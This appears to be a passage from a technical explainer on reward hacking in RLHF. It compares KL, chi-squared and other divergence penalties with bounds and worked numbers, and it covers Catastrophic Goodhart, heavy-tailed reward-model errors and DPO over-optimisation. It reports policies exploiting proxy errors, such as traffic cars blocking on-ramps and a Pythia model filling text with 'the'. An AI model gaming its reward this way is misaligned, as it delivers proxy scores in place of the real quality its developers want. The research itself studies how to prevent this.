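For one hypothetical prompt, π_ref gives a flawed response with probability 10^(−6), and the reward model mistakenly scores it 20β above all the others, which have equal scores. For another, π_ref gives a good response with probability 0.1, and the reward model correctly scores it 20β above the others.

Under KL, the flawed response's odds rise by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, from one in a million to 485 to 1, which is a probability of 0.998. With a penalty of (β/2)χ², its density ratio is very close to 1 + 20 = 21, so its probability is 0.000021.

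| Penalty | Flawed response (from 10^(−6)) | Good response (from 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| KL, coefficient β | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| KL, coefficient 6.57β | 0.000021 | 0.70 |
| Halved chi-squared | 0.000021 | 1 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 0.000018 | 0.9996 |
| Forward KL | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilizer with q = 1/21 | 0.000021 | 1 |

Forward KL gives the two responses almost the same final probability, although one was 100,000 times as likely under the reference policy. Chi-squared keeps their probabilities far apart, but it uses only the proxy reward and the reference probability, so it would have given the rare response the same 0.000021 even if that response had been excellent.

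### Whether a larger β would do the same

A larger KL coefficient can hold the flawed response to 0.000021, but it also limits how much the good response gains. The flawed response's lead must be only 3.04 times the coefficient, because e^3.04 is about 21, and that requires a coefficient of 6.57β, as in the second row of the table. The good response's odds start at 1 to 9 and also rise by a factor of 21, so its probability reaches only 0.70. Under chi-squared, a lead of 10β is enough to give the good response all the probability.

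If the KL coefficient is small enough for the good response to reach a probability of 0.99, the flawed response reaches 0.00089, about 42 times its probability under chi-squared. No single KL coefficient matches chi-squared on both prompts.

The reason is visible in another of the reward transformations in *EMA Policy Gradient*. As long as every response keeps some probability, the halved chi-squared policy is the one KL would select if the reward were

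β ln(1 + (r̂ − λ)/β)

plus a constant. For the flawed response this shrinks a lead of 20β to β ln 21, which is the 3.04β above. Changing β in a KL penalty stretches or shrinks every reward gap by the same factor, whereas the logarithm shrinks large gaps much more than small ones. For the good response, chi-squared removes the alternatives entirely, which KL could match only if their rewards were minus infinity.

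The same holds for the three summaries when each penalty uses its own best coefficient. The highest average true reward is about 0.82 for KL, at β ≈ 0.09, and 0.87 for halved chi-squared, at β ≈ 0.094. Chi-squared can drop the mediocre summary while making the odd formula only three times as likely. These numbers are invented, but Huang and colleagues construct a four-response case in which no β lets KL match the mixed penalty.

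When the flawed and good responses compete on the same prompt, how the penalties compare depends on the two responses' relative proxy rewards. If the rewards are equal, every smooth penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the flawed response remains 100,000 times rarer than the good one, with a probability of 0.00001 even under KL with coefficient β. But if the flawed response's reward is 30β above that of the ordinary responses and the good one's is 20β above, the flawed response has a probability of 0.18 under the same KL penalty and 0.00002 under halved chi-squared.

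Equal coefficients are a fair comparison only for small changes. For rewards close to their average r̄ under π_ref, any smooth penalty gives

u ≈ 1 + (r̂ − r̄)/(β f″(1))

When reward differences are small, KL and halved chi-squared select nearly the same policy. A response whose reward is 0.1β above average has a density ratio of about 1.105 under KL and 1.1 under halved chi-squared. The full chi-squared and mixed penalties have twice the f″(1), so they move the policy about half as far at the same β. An experiment that uses one β for every penalty therefore mixes differences in strength with differences in shape, and separating them requires tuning β for each penalty.

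## Why chi-squared divergence limits the damage from reward errors

A policy's average reward error is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from π_ref, multiplied by √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from π_ref. Fitting the reward model to comparisons of reference responses keeps the root-mean-square error small, and a chi-squared penalty keeps the multiplier small. The bound holds whichever responses the reward model gets wrong. In the worst case, no method can improve on the resulting guarantee by more than a constant factor.

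### From errors on reference data to errors under the policy

Let e be the error on one response, meaning its proxy reward minus its true reward. An average over responses from π equals an average over responses from π_ref weighted by the density ratio u, so

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[u · |e|]

where the subscript names the policy that supplies the responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

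E_ref[u · |e|] ≤ √E_ref[u²] · √E_ref[e²]

The average of u² under π_ref is the average of u under π, which is the coverage coefficient, 1 + χ². With ε for the root-mean-square error under π_ref,

E_π[|e|] ≤ ε √(1 + χ²)

Suppose the reward model over-scores the one-in-a-million nonsense response by 10 and makes no other mistakes. Then ε is 10 × √(10^(−6)), or 0.01. A policy that gives the nonsense response half the time has a χ² of about 250,000, so the inequality limits its average error to at most about 0.01 × 500 = 5. The actual average error is half of 10, also 5. The KL divergence of this policy is only 6.2, and a bound based on KL would need an assumption about how rare large errors are.

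Adding a constant to every proxy reward increases ε without changing what training does. A second version of the inequality avoids this. Because u − 1 averages to zero under π_ref, we can subtract the average error first:

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ s √χ²

Here s is the standard deviation of the error under π_ref, and the left side is how much the gain in proxy reward exceeds the gain in true reward. For the three summaries in the first section, s is 0.096 and χ² is 1.69, so this difference can be at most 0.125. It was 0.086, because the proxy reward rose by 0.050 while the true reward fell by 0.036.

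### What fitting the reward model controls

Other bounds split the product of density ratio and error differently. The quantilizer's guarantee uses the largest density ratio and the average cost, but the largest ratio can be far above the average ratio. A total variation bound uses the largest error, which is usually unknown. The chi-squared bound uses the squared error on reference responses, which more data can reduce.

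Huang and colleagues show this for preference data. They draw two responses from π_ref and compare the reward gap that the fitted model predicts with the true gap. If the true reward is among the candidate reward models, their bound on the average squared difference between these gaps shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. This average equals 2s² when the two draws are independent, so their result also bounds the s in the inequality above. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound on s, which lets the policy's χ² divergence from π_ref be four times as large for the same possible overstatement.

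The bound on the squared difference also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, which Huang and colleagues regard as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, people choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the reward gap is 5 and 99.9% when it is 7, so it is hard to estimate the size of a large gap from their choices. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the inequality still holds with whatever error remains.

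### How the penalty covers its own errors

Three steps turn the inequality into a guarantee about training. Suppose training finds the policy π̂ that maximises the average proxy reward minus (β/2)χ². We compare π̂ with any other policy π*, and write Ĉ and C for their respective coverage coefficients.

1. The true reward of π* exceeds its proxy reward by at most ε√C.
2. The proxy reward of π* exceeds that of π̂ by at most β(C − Ĉ)/2, because otherwise training would have preferred π*.
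3. The proxy reward of π̂ exceeds its true reward by at most ε√Ĉ.

Adding these up, the true reward of π̂ falls short of that of π* by at most

ε√C + βC/2 + (ε√Ĉ − βĈ/2)

As π̂ moves away from π_ref, its possible error grows like √Ĉ while its penalty grows like Ĉ. The term in brackets therefore never exceeds ε²/(2β), and the shortfall, or *regret*, is at most

ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves a bound of this form, up to constants. Setting β = ε/√C reduces it to 2ε√C. This bound depends on how well the reference data cover the policy we would like to match, but not on how well they cover the trained policy. Huang and colleagues call this approach *pessimism*, meaning that training gives a policy a lower score where the data leave its reward uncertain.

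Choosing the best β requires knowing both ε and C. Setting β = ε weakens the guarantee for policies with poor coverage. But the trained policy's true reward is still at most 2ε below that of the reference policy π_ref, whose coverage coefficient is 1.

### Why no other method can do much better

A cleverer method might seem able to escape the dependence on coverage. Proposition 2.3 in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* rules this out. Take any method and any C between 16 and the highest coverage coefficient a policy can have. Then there is a true reward, a proxy with root-mean-square error of at most ε, and a policy with coverage of at most C that beats the method's policy by at least

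¼ ε√C

With ε = 0.05 and C = 16, every method has a regret of at least 0.05 in some case. The chi-squared penalty with β = 0.0125 keeps the regret to at most 0.4 in every case. This upper bound is eight times the lower bound, and that ratio stays the same as ε and C change.

The proof uses a proxy that scores every response zero, so the method must choose a policy with no information about quality. If that policy's coverage coefficient is above C/8, the true reward is set so that π_ref would have been better. Otherwise, it is set to favour a policy further from π_ref. In both cases, the error on each response is proportional to the difference between its probabilities under the chosen policy and the better one, divided by its probability under π_ref. Errors of this form make Cauchy–Schwarz an equality. No method can therefore avoid the square-root dependence on coverage, and a better proof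 could improve only the constant.

The proposition describes the worst case. A real reward model's errors need not match the policy's changes this closely, although training does push the policy toward responses that the model over-scores. The proof also allows true rewards of any size. When rewards lie in a fixed range, regret cannot exceed the width of that range, so the lower bound can apply only while the errors it requires fit within the range. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* also notes that squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, which would make the bounds conservative.

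### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues start from correlation instead of squared error. They standardise both rewards, subtracting each one's average under π_ref and dividing by its standard deviation there. With Z̃ for the standardised proxy and Z for the standardised true reward, the proxy is *r-correlated* if

E_ref[Z̃ Z] = r, with r > 0

(From here on, r is this correlation, not the true reward.) Their definition of reward hacking from the first section applies to proxies of this kind. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. A policy trained to maximise average speed made the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting.

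If a proxy's mean squared error under π_ref is at most a fraction η of the true reward's variance, then the proxy is also r-correlated, with r at least 1 − η.

Their main result, Theorem 5.1, gives a lower limit on the change in true reward. With both gains measured relative to π_ref and in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Laidlaw and colleagues state it for the states and actions that a policy visits over time, which reduces to this form when the policy gives one response to each prompt. The proof applies the earlier inequality to Z̃ − rZ, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not predict. Its average under π_ref is zero and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r², so

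E_π[Z̃] − r E_π[Z] ≤ √(1 − r²) · √χ²

and rearranging gives the theorem. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation, the guaranteed true gain is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 at χ² = 1. At χ² = 4 it is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, and the theorem no longer excludes reward hacking.

The factor 1/r seems to reward a worse proxy. But the proxy gain can never exceed √χ² standard deviations, again by Cauchy–Schwarz, so the guarantee is at most

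√χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r

The multiplier of √χ² is 0.5 for r = 0.8 and only 0.15 for r = 0.3.

Multiplying the right side of the theorem by rσ, where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under π_ref, gives a training objective:

maximise average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

No penalty is needed when the proxy is perfectly correlated with the true reward, and λ approaches σ as the correlation disappears. Taking the square root of the chi-squared divergence doesn't change the kind of policy that training selects, because at the optimum the penalty acts like (β/2)χ² with β = λ/√χ².

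For the three summaries, r is 0.82 and σ is 0.093, which makes λ about 0.053. The best policy under this objective gives the good summary 92.4% of the time, the odd formula 7.6% of the time and the mediocre summary never. The theorem guarantees this policy a true gain of at least 0.52 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.76.

### The exact worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak and calculate the worst case exactly. Among all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy, the lowest possible true gain is

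r g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

where g is the proxy gain in standard deviations. The formula has a geometric explanation. Treat u − 1 as an arrow with squared length χ². Its component along the proxy has length g, which leaves √(χ² − g²) at right angles. The true reward has a component r along the proxy and √(1 − r²) at right angles to it, and the worst case is when the two right-angle components point in opposite directions.

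| χ² (r = 0.8, g = 1) | Theorem 5.1 | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The exact calculation gives larger guaranteed gains, but both bounds reach zero at χ² = g²/(1 − r²), so it does not rule out reward hacking for any additional policies.

For a single prompt, the chi-squared policies of the previous section have u − 1 proportional to the standardised proxy as long as no response falls below the cut-off. Then χ² equals g², so the second term in the first row disappears and the true gain is exactly r times the proxy gain. If r is positive, the policy's true reward cannot fall below that of π_ref. In the three-summary example, this covers every β above about 0.094, the value at which halved chi-squared reached its highest true reward.

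### Where the guarantee runs out

It may be impossible to raise the lower bound in Theorem 5.1 above zero, even when a better policy exists. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this in Lemma A.3 with a small example for each r. For r = 0.5, the example has two prompts, and the first comes up two-thirds of the time.

| Prompt | Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
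| First | Good | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| First | Bad | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Second | Only response | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Always giving the good response raises true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the theorem guarantees only a change of at least −0.60. The guarantee is also negative for smaller moves in the same direction. If training maximises the bound successfully, the policy will stay at π_ref, where the bound is zero. This avoids reward hacking but misses an improvement that the proxy had ranked correctly.

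Here, three-quarters of the proxy's variance lies between the two prompts, and no policy can change which prompts arrive. If we subtract each prompt's average reward under π_ref from both rewards, the correlation becomes 1 and the guarantee becomes 0.82, the true gain. Preference comparisons don't determine those averages anyway. For single responses to prompts, if the adjusted correlation is positive, a small enough shift towards higher proxy reward always has a positive guarantee. In longer tasks, an agent can't as freely adjust how often it visits each state, and Laidlaw and colleagues rely on their experiments to show that the bound can often be raised in practice.

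The theorem also requires the policy to stay within the support of π_ref, the set of responses with positive reference probability. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be outside the support. Language models formally satisfy the support condition, but the limit is loose for very rare text. A response with a reference probability of 10^(−12) could have a true reward 100,000 standard deviations below average and account for only 1% of the variance.

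When an agent's density ratios must be estimated, a poor estimate can make it hard to detect that the agent has left the reference policy's support. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still visited states and actions that the reference policy never reached. They attribute this to undertraining the network that estimates the ratios, and further training greatly reduced these visits.

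The correlation r is harder to check because measuring it requires the true reward. Liu and colleagues write that there is no principled way to choose r, and they object that the earlier experiments chose it by looking at the true reward. They instead trained policies with several values of r and kept the value whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for blood glucose. But each worst case was calculated using an assumed r, so this procedure doesn't reveal the actual correlation.

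Developers who overestimate r will also overestimate how large χ² can get before the guarantee stops being positive. With a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation, that limit is 5.3 if r is 0.9, but only 1.6 if r is 0.6. Developers could estimate r by having people carefully score a sample of reference responses, because r is defined using only the reference policy. But a sample of 10,000 would still have a 99% chance of missing a one-in-a-million response, however badly the reward model scores it.

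## When a KL penalty is enough and when it fails

A KL penalty limits the damage from reward errors if large errors are exponentially rare under π_ref. If they are more common than that, a policy's average error can grow without limit while its KL divergence from π_ref stays close to zero. A chi-squared penalty limits the damage as long as the errors have finite variance. Most published measurements suggest that reward models have tails light enough for a KL penalty to work, but the samples are too small to include the rare responses on which the two penalties differ most.

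### Light and heavy tails

As before, e is the error on a response, its proxy reward minus its true reward. Training favours over-scored responses, so the relevant tail is the upper one, P(e > t), the probability under π_ref that the error exceeds t. The error is *heavy-tailed* if this probability eventually falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. It is *light-tailed* if exp(λe) has a finite average under π_ref for some positive λ. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. Lognormal distributions and power laws such as P(e > t) = t^(−3) have heavy tails.

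### Matching a divergence to a tail

The *convex conjugate* of f is f*(t), the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u ≥ 0. It follows at once that ut ≤ f(u) + f*(t), which is the Fenchel–Young inequality. Setting u to the density ratio and t to λe, then averaging over π_ref, gives

E_π[e] ≤ (1/λ) · ( D_f(π ‖ π_ref) + E_ref[f*(λe)] ), for any λ > 0

A small divergence therefore limits the error only if the last term is finite for some λ. When f grows more slowly, f* grows faster, so the tail has to be lighter.

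| Penalty | f*(t) for large t | What the errors need under π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon, total variation | infinite | an upper limit |
| KL | exp(t − 1) | a finite average of exp(λe) for some λ > 0 |
| Chi-squared, mixed chi-squared | grows like t² | finite variance |
| Cap on the density ratio (quantilizer) | grows like t | a finite average |

For KL, subtracting the best constant from λe before applying the inequality gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

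E_π[e] ≤ (1/λ) · ( KL + ln E_ref[exp(λe)] )

For half the chi-squared divergence, f*(t) = t + t²/2 when t ≥ −1, and choosing the best λ gives the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the previous section.

Some tails lie between the two. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study errors whose tail decays like exp(−t^θ), with θ below 1. They use a function that grows like u (ln u)^(1/θ), which is steeper than KL's but much flatter than chi-squared's. For these errors, chi-squared is stricter than necessary.

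### What KL guarantees when tails are light

Write ē for the average error under π_ref. The error is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if ln E_ref[exp(λ(e − ē))] is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, as it is for a normal error with standard deviation σ. Choosing λ = √(2KL)/σ in the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives

E_π[e] − ē ≤ √(2σ² KL)

If a policy gives a one-in-a-million response half the time, its KL divergence from the reference policy is 6.2. The KL bound then limits the added error to 3.5σ, whereas the chi-squared bound allows 500σ. The KL bound is much tighter here because it assumes the error is normally distributed, and a normal error exceeds 4.8σ less than once in a million responses. The chi-squared bound has to allow for any error with the same variance.

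A KL penalty also covers its own errors, up to a point. With λ = 1/β, the bound shows that the trained policy's true reward is below that of π_ref by at most

β ln E_ref[exp((e − ē)/β)]

which is no more than σ²/(2β) for sub-Gaussian errors. At β = 0.05, the quantity to average is exp(20(e − ē)), and a few large errors can make that enormous even when the tail is technically light.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

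*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail badly when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π_ref. In that case, by Theorem 1, a distribution can have an average proxy reward as high as we like while its KL divergence from π_ref is as small as we like.

The proof raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average, and the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/P(e > t)). For an exponential tail the logarithm equals t, so the KL divergence stays near c wherever the threshold is. For a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the divergence shrinks to zero. With c = 10:

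| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if P(e > t) = exp(−t) | KL if P(e > t) = t^(−3) | χ² if P(e > t) = t^(−3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 1.1 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.020 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The middle row is easy to check by hand with a single event. Suppose a kind of response has probability 10^(−12) under π_ref and an error of 10,000, and a policy raises its probability to 0.001.

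KL: 0.001 × ln(10^9) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.020 nats

Chi-squared: 0.001² / 10^(−12) ≈ 1,000,000

Added error: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10

The policy gains 10 in proxy reward, all of it from error in the reward model. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty for this is 0.001 and the halved chi-squared penalty is 25,000. The reward model would have looked very accurate on π_ref's own responses, where its root-mean-square error is only 0.01.

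Theorem 3 in the same paper extends the result to language models, which build a response token by token and receive a reward for the finished text. By Theorem 2, if a quantity is light-tailed under π_ref, its average can't move far when KL is small. So if the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their true reward ends up no higher than that of π_ref. This argument does not require error and true reward to be independent, because a small KL divergence limits how much the light-tailed true reward can change.

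A fixed β would not normally lead to these low-KL policies. In the single-event example, the best policy at β = 0.05 gives the over-scored response almost every time, with a KL divergence of 27.6 and a penalty of 1.4. Only a β above about 360 would keep that response below half of the samples. With a truly heavy-tailed reward, the KL-penalised objective has no maximum at any β. Kwa and colleagues accept that true reward might then rise or fall, depending on how training proceeds. They think the catastrophic outcome is more likely when developers cap KL or keep adjusting β to hit a KL target, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

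They also produced the failure deliberately by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, a KL target of 0.5, and a heavy-tailed bonus for the number of times the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the proxy reward passed a billion and "the" filled the responses. They point out that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

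### When a weaker penalty raises true reward

By Theorem 4, if error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the expected true reward without limit.

The exponential form of the KL policy explains why. Where V is the true reward and e is the error, training multiplies a response's probability by exp((V + e)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(e/β). If V and e are independent under π_ref and exp(e/β) has a finite average, the second factor does not change the distribution of V. The policy then reaches the same true reward as it would if trained on V itself, but with a larger KL divergence from π_ref.

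Real reward models don't behave this way, since Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to dependence between error and true reward. They give an example in which the true reward is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of it. The error has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Selecting responses with ever higher proxy rewards then brings the true reward to 1 and no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the responses with noisy scores, those with a true reward near 1 need the least error to reach a high total.)

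Training can also do harm when the proxy's error depends on the true reward. Suppose π_ref gives good responses (true reward 1) and bad ones (true reward 0) equally often, and the proxy's errors are normal with standard deviation 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones. On average, KL training multiplies the probability of good responses by exp(1/β + 1/(2β²)) and of bad ones by exp(2/β²), up to a common factor, so it favours the bad ones whenever β is below 1.5. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for best-of-N: with normal errors, the highest scores eventually come from the quality level with the noisiest errors. In one of the paper's simulations of this failure, the proxy still ranked responses correctly 83% of the time.

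Heavy-tailed error is also a problem for other methods. Theorem 5 shows that when a policy keeps only the responses above a proxy-reward threshold, as a quantilizer does, the average true reward returns to its π_ref value as the threshold rises, provided the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. A different penalty can limit the loss, but it can't recover quality when the scores consist almost entirely of error.

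These heavy-tail results all assume that true reward has a lighter tail than the error. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, which contains an earlier version of the argument, expects both true reward and error to be extremely heavy-tailed. In that case the outcome depends on how the two are related, and judging by tail weight alone can mislead. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case where a lighter error tail makes the true goal fall faster.

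### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 2 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates the exponent of a power law from the largest values. The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's responses looked roughly normal. An outlier made Starling's scores on random text ambiguous.

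Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against a base score of 0.33 for Llama, but its log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. They concluded that the reward models were consistent with light tails.

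Measurements on newer models mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics. The distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% in every case shown. *BEACON* (2025) found roughly normal scores from a Nemotron reward model, with some outliers at the low end. Aouad and colleagues plotted their gold model's scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions were skewed by low outliers, which training does not push the model to produce.

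*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails from light to heavy across 500 prompts, but it uses "heavy" differently. Its rewards are bounded, and a heavy tail means that many responses score close to the maximum.

All these studies measure scores, and even a light-tailed score can be highest for wrong responses. Tasks with checkable answers show this more directly. *Whether or Where?* covers 13 reward models on five such tasks. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses contained a smaller share of correct answers than the full set. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the means and variances suggested that wrong answers may dominate the highest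 scores.

Estimates of tail weight are also fragile. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied scores from a toxicity classifier. A difference of 0.28 in the tail index between two conditions shrank to 0.009 when the sample grew from 2,000 prompts to 30,000. Another apparent heavy tail appeared only because the classifier squeezes its scores between 0 and 1. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric tail model or test whether their estimates were stable.

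Rewards can also develop a heavy upper tail during training, even when the rewards for ordinary responses don't show one. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack the same Skywork model with token strings that didn't have to make sense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. They also tested Rényi divergences, a family whose order-2 member equals ln(1 + χ²). At orders 2 and 4, the tail was lighter than under KL, and the separate model's score levelled off without falling.

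They saw the same contrast after making an ordinary proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. But every run used β = 1, and raising the reward to a power also magnifies any reward above 1, so the experiments don't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength. A larger β for KL might have narrowed the gap.

### Why bounded rewards do not settle the matter

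A reward model with a limited context length can score only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Developers can also clip rewards to a fixed range. Either way, the proxy reward can no longer grow without limit while KL shrinks to zero.

The remaining guarantee may still be weak. Errors within a range of width R are sub-Gaussian with σ at most R/2, so the added error is at most R √(KL/2). This bound depends on the range of the errors, not their typical size, so a reward model that fits the reference data better does not improve it.

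For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary responses have a true reward of 0.25, and the reward model scores them correctly, but it gives a score of 1 to a worthless response that π_ref produces once in a million samples. The reward model's root-mean-square error under π_ref is 0.001. At β = 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless response 77% of the time, and the average true reward drops from 0.25 to 0.06. Under a halved chi-squared penalty with the same β, the best policy gives that response 16 times in a million.

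Raising the KL coefficient to 0.1 would limit the worthless response to about 0.2%, but it would also limit responses that deserve their high scores, as in the earlier comparison of flawed and good responses.

Clipping also has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. With a bounded reward, it would have no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses.

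### When chi-squared fails too

If errors have infinite variance, a small chi-squared divergence doesn't limit the average error either. Take P(e > t) = t^(−1.5), which has a finite average but infinite variance. Raising the probability of exceeding t to 10/t again adds at least 10 to the average error. The chi-squared divergence is about 100/√t, which falls from 10 at t = 100 to 1 at t = 10,000 and 0.1 at t = 1,000,000.

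*What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) derives the general rule for models of financial and other risks. If the reference has a power-law tail t^(−a), distributions within a given chi-squared divergence of it can have power-law tails with any exponent above a/2. An exponent of 1 or less means an infinite average, so the worst-case average is infinite whenever a is below 2, which is also when the reference's variance is infinite.

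Steeper penalties can handle reward errors with heavier tails. If f grows like u^α, the errors need a finite moment of order α/(α − 1), so α = 4 would be enough for the t^(−1.5) tail. Language models produce finitely many texts, so the variance of their reward errors is always finite, but it can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. A single error of 10 million on a response with probability 10^(−12) makes the root-mean-square error at least 10.

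## Training directly on preferences with a chi-squared penalty

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss contains a KL penalty through the term ln u, where u is the density ratio. χPO, a method from Huang and colleagues, replaces ln u with u + ln u, which adds a chi-squared penalty. Its guarantee then depends on how well the data cover one good policy, whereas DPO's depends on how well they cover every policy that training might choose. In experiments, χPO's performance degraded much less than DPO's under long training and small β, but the two methods' best scores were nearly the same.

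### From the KL-optimal policy to a loss on comparisons

A KL penalty selects the policy π = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearrange this formula so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Computing Z would take a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. Every policy therefore implies a probability for each recorded choice, and training can look directly for the policy that makes those choices most probable. With u₊ and u₋ for the density ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss on one pair is

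−ln σ(β ln u₊ − β ln u₋), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The quantity β ln u is the response's *implied reward*. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight β · σ(β ln u₋ − β ln u₊). The weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the chosen response's implied reward rises relative to the rejected one's. Training needs only a fixed set of comparisons, so the model doesn't need to generate text during training.

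### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no reward model to exploit, yet its policies still get worse when training runs too long or β is too small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related losses, with seven values of β, on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with those in the dataset. The models' win rates showed the rise and fall described earlier, and runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest model was the most resistant to over-optimisation.

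*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the problem in DPO as overfitting to the training set. Repeated examples can't be the whole cause, because the problem can appear a quarter of the way through the first epoch, before the model has seen any comparison twice. *Scaling Laws* points to how little the loss constrains the policy. The loss on each pair depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so both responses can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. The probability they lose goes to responses that nobody compared.

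The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this *preference displacement*. Some of it is harmless. If π_ref has already learned to imitate the chosen responses, their average log-ratio is roughly minus the forward KL divergence, so it has to fall whenever the policy moves away from π_ref. In the Pythia experiments, win rates rose at first while this average fell, and dropped only later.

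Over-optimisation is hard to detect from the training statistics. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell in every model they tried. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one.

### Replacing the logarithm

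For other penalties, the same rearrangement gives r = β f′(u) + λ, provided that every response keeps some probability. Halved chi-squared does not meet this condition. It gives zero probability to every response below its cut-off, so these responses all have the same implied reward, −β, however low their actual rewards are.

The mixed penalty avoids this because its KL part keeps every probability positive. Huang and colleagues call its derivative, φ(u) = u + ln u, the *link function*, and the χPO loss on one pair is

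−ln σ( clip[ β φ(u₊) − β φ(u₋) ] )

The KL part can have any weight γ in (0, 1] without changing the form of the guarantee. Clipping keeps the implied reward gap between −2R_max and 2R_max, where true rewards lie between 0 and R_max. If the gap for a preference pair is outside those limits, the loss is flat and the pair no longer affects training.

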